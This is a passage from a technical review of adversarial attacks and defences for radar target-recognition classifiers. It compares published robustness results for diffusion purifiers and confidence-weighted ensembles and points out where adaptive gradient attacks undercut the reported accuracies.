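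Backpropagating through a diffusion model takes a lot of memory because the attack must go through every denoising step. A common shortcut is to run the defence normally but treat its output as equal to its input when computing gradients. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that this works fairly well against simple filters and JPEG compression, which leave an image almost unchanged, but much less well against diffusion models. It should work even worse against semantic smoothing, where the output shows the vehicle from another direction, so its pixels no longer line up with the input's.

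An attack may need less computation if it doesn't run the diffusion model. The input affects each new view through the feature image from step 4, so an attacker could look for a small change to the input that makes the feature images of a T72 resemble those of a T62. This search might not find the most harmful change, but it would quickly show whether the generator is easy to mislead.

### What adaptive attacks did to similar defences for photographs

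The defences most similar to semantic smoothing are purifiers, which use a generative model to clean an image before classification. DiffPure, the best known, adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) corrected several errors in how earlier tests computed gradients through such purifiers. It also tested the defence with a vote over ten purified copies, much as in semantic smoothing. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 256 CIFAR-10 images, with attacks at 8/255.

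| Purifier | Clean | Shortcut gradients | Full gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 91.02 | 72.27 | 39.45 |
| GDMP, a guided version | 92.19 | 53.52 | 16.8 |

Both attacks in the table take the purifier into account, yet their results differ by more than 30 points. Sampling error is at most about ±6 points, far less than this gap. An adaptive test can therefore also be misleading if its gradients are poor.

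MimicDiffusion, a more worrying parallel, starts from pure noise like the SAR generator and uses the input only to guide the result, so no original pixels survive. Its published accuracy under attack was 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues found that the original test had omitted gradients through the guidance, which still lets an attacker influence the new image. When they included those gradients, accuracy fell to 25.78%, even with a vote over 128 copies.

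Kassis and colleagues attribute this to weaknesses in the diffusion model, which is itself a neural network. An attack with accurate gradients steers the model into producing images that the classifier mislabels. They also built an attack that spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels and limits visible difference instead of using a pixel budget. This attack cut DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% with voting. Putting an adversarially trained classifier behind the purifier did not help, and accuracy was 0.78%.

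Other tests had similar results. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that 100 steps of PGD with averaged full gradients reduced a diffusion purifier's worst-case accuracy to 14.1% on 64 images that it had previously classified correctly. The test took two days on two data-centre graphics cards, which may be why such tests are rare. *CLIPure* (2025) describes a purifier that works on a network's internal representation. An appendix reports that a break in the gradient computation had hidden the method's weakness to adaptive attacks.

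Some newer purifiers have held up better so far. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) adjusts the image step by step until it is plausible under a diffusion model at several noise levels. Against an attack using approximate gradients, its two-level version kept 88.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 65% to 66% for the adversarially trained networks in the comparison and 51.25% for DiffPure. A stronger attack that followed the whole purification process cut the 88.27% to 71.09%. A variant with an added model of adversarial changes kept 87.50% under the same attack. These last two figures come from 128 images and from the defence's own inventors, and inventors' adaptive tests of their defences have often proved too weak.

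We can't predict the accuracy of semantic smoothing from these numbers, since the images, generators and budgets differ. An attacker can change an image much less at 1.3/255 than at 8/255, and semantic smoothing may keep much of its accuracy at the smaller budget. But the 94.18% should carry less weight than the 75% to 84% that the *ARMOR* networks kept under attacks computed directly on them, with a budget six times as large.

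### Ensembles and other defences at test time

An ensemble votes over several networks instead of several images. Oveis, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Based Bayesian Model Averaging for Enhancing Classification Resilience Against Adversarial Perturbations*, combined four image networks on MSTAR and gave the more confident ones more weight. They measure the uncertainty of network k by its entropy Hₖ and weight its answer in proportion to exp(−Hₖ):

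Hₖ = −Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ, summed over the ten types i

The entropy is 0 when a network assigns all its probability to one type and log 10 when it assigns equal probability to all ten. A network in the second case therefore still gets a tenth of the weight of one in the first.

Weighting votes by confidence is risky under attack, because adversarial examples often make a network confidently wrong. In one example from Oveis and colleagues, FGSM at 0.05 and above produced a wrong answer with high confidence. If an attack makes one network confidently wrong and only lowers the confidence of the other three, the wrong network's vote gets the most weight.

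Their test did not create that situation. They computed FGSM on a fifth, simpler network outside the ensemble, whose accuracy fell from 97% to 46% at a budget of 0.02. The attack did less damage to the four networks in the ensemble, and the weighted combination did best at every budget. They show the ensemble's results only in a chart, so the size of the gain is hard to state. An adaptive attack would be simple because the ensemble has no random parts, so PGD could follow the gradient of its combined output.

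The radar purifier in *Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* uses a variational autoencoder. Such a network normally works in a single pass, so an adaptive test that uses full gradients should need far less computation than it would with a diffusion model.

Ye and colleagues' detector for scatterer attacks also marks where scatterers were probably added to a suspicious image, and in the best case it found over 90% of them. An analyst could then check whether a bright spot belongs to the vehicle, though an attacker who knew about the detector could look for scatterers that do not trigger it.
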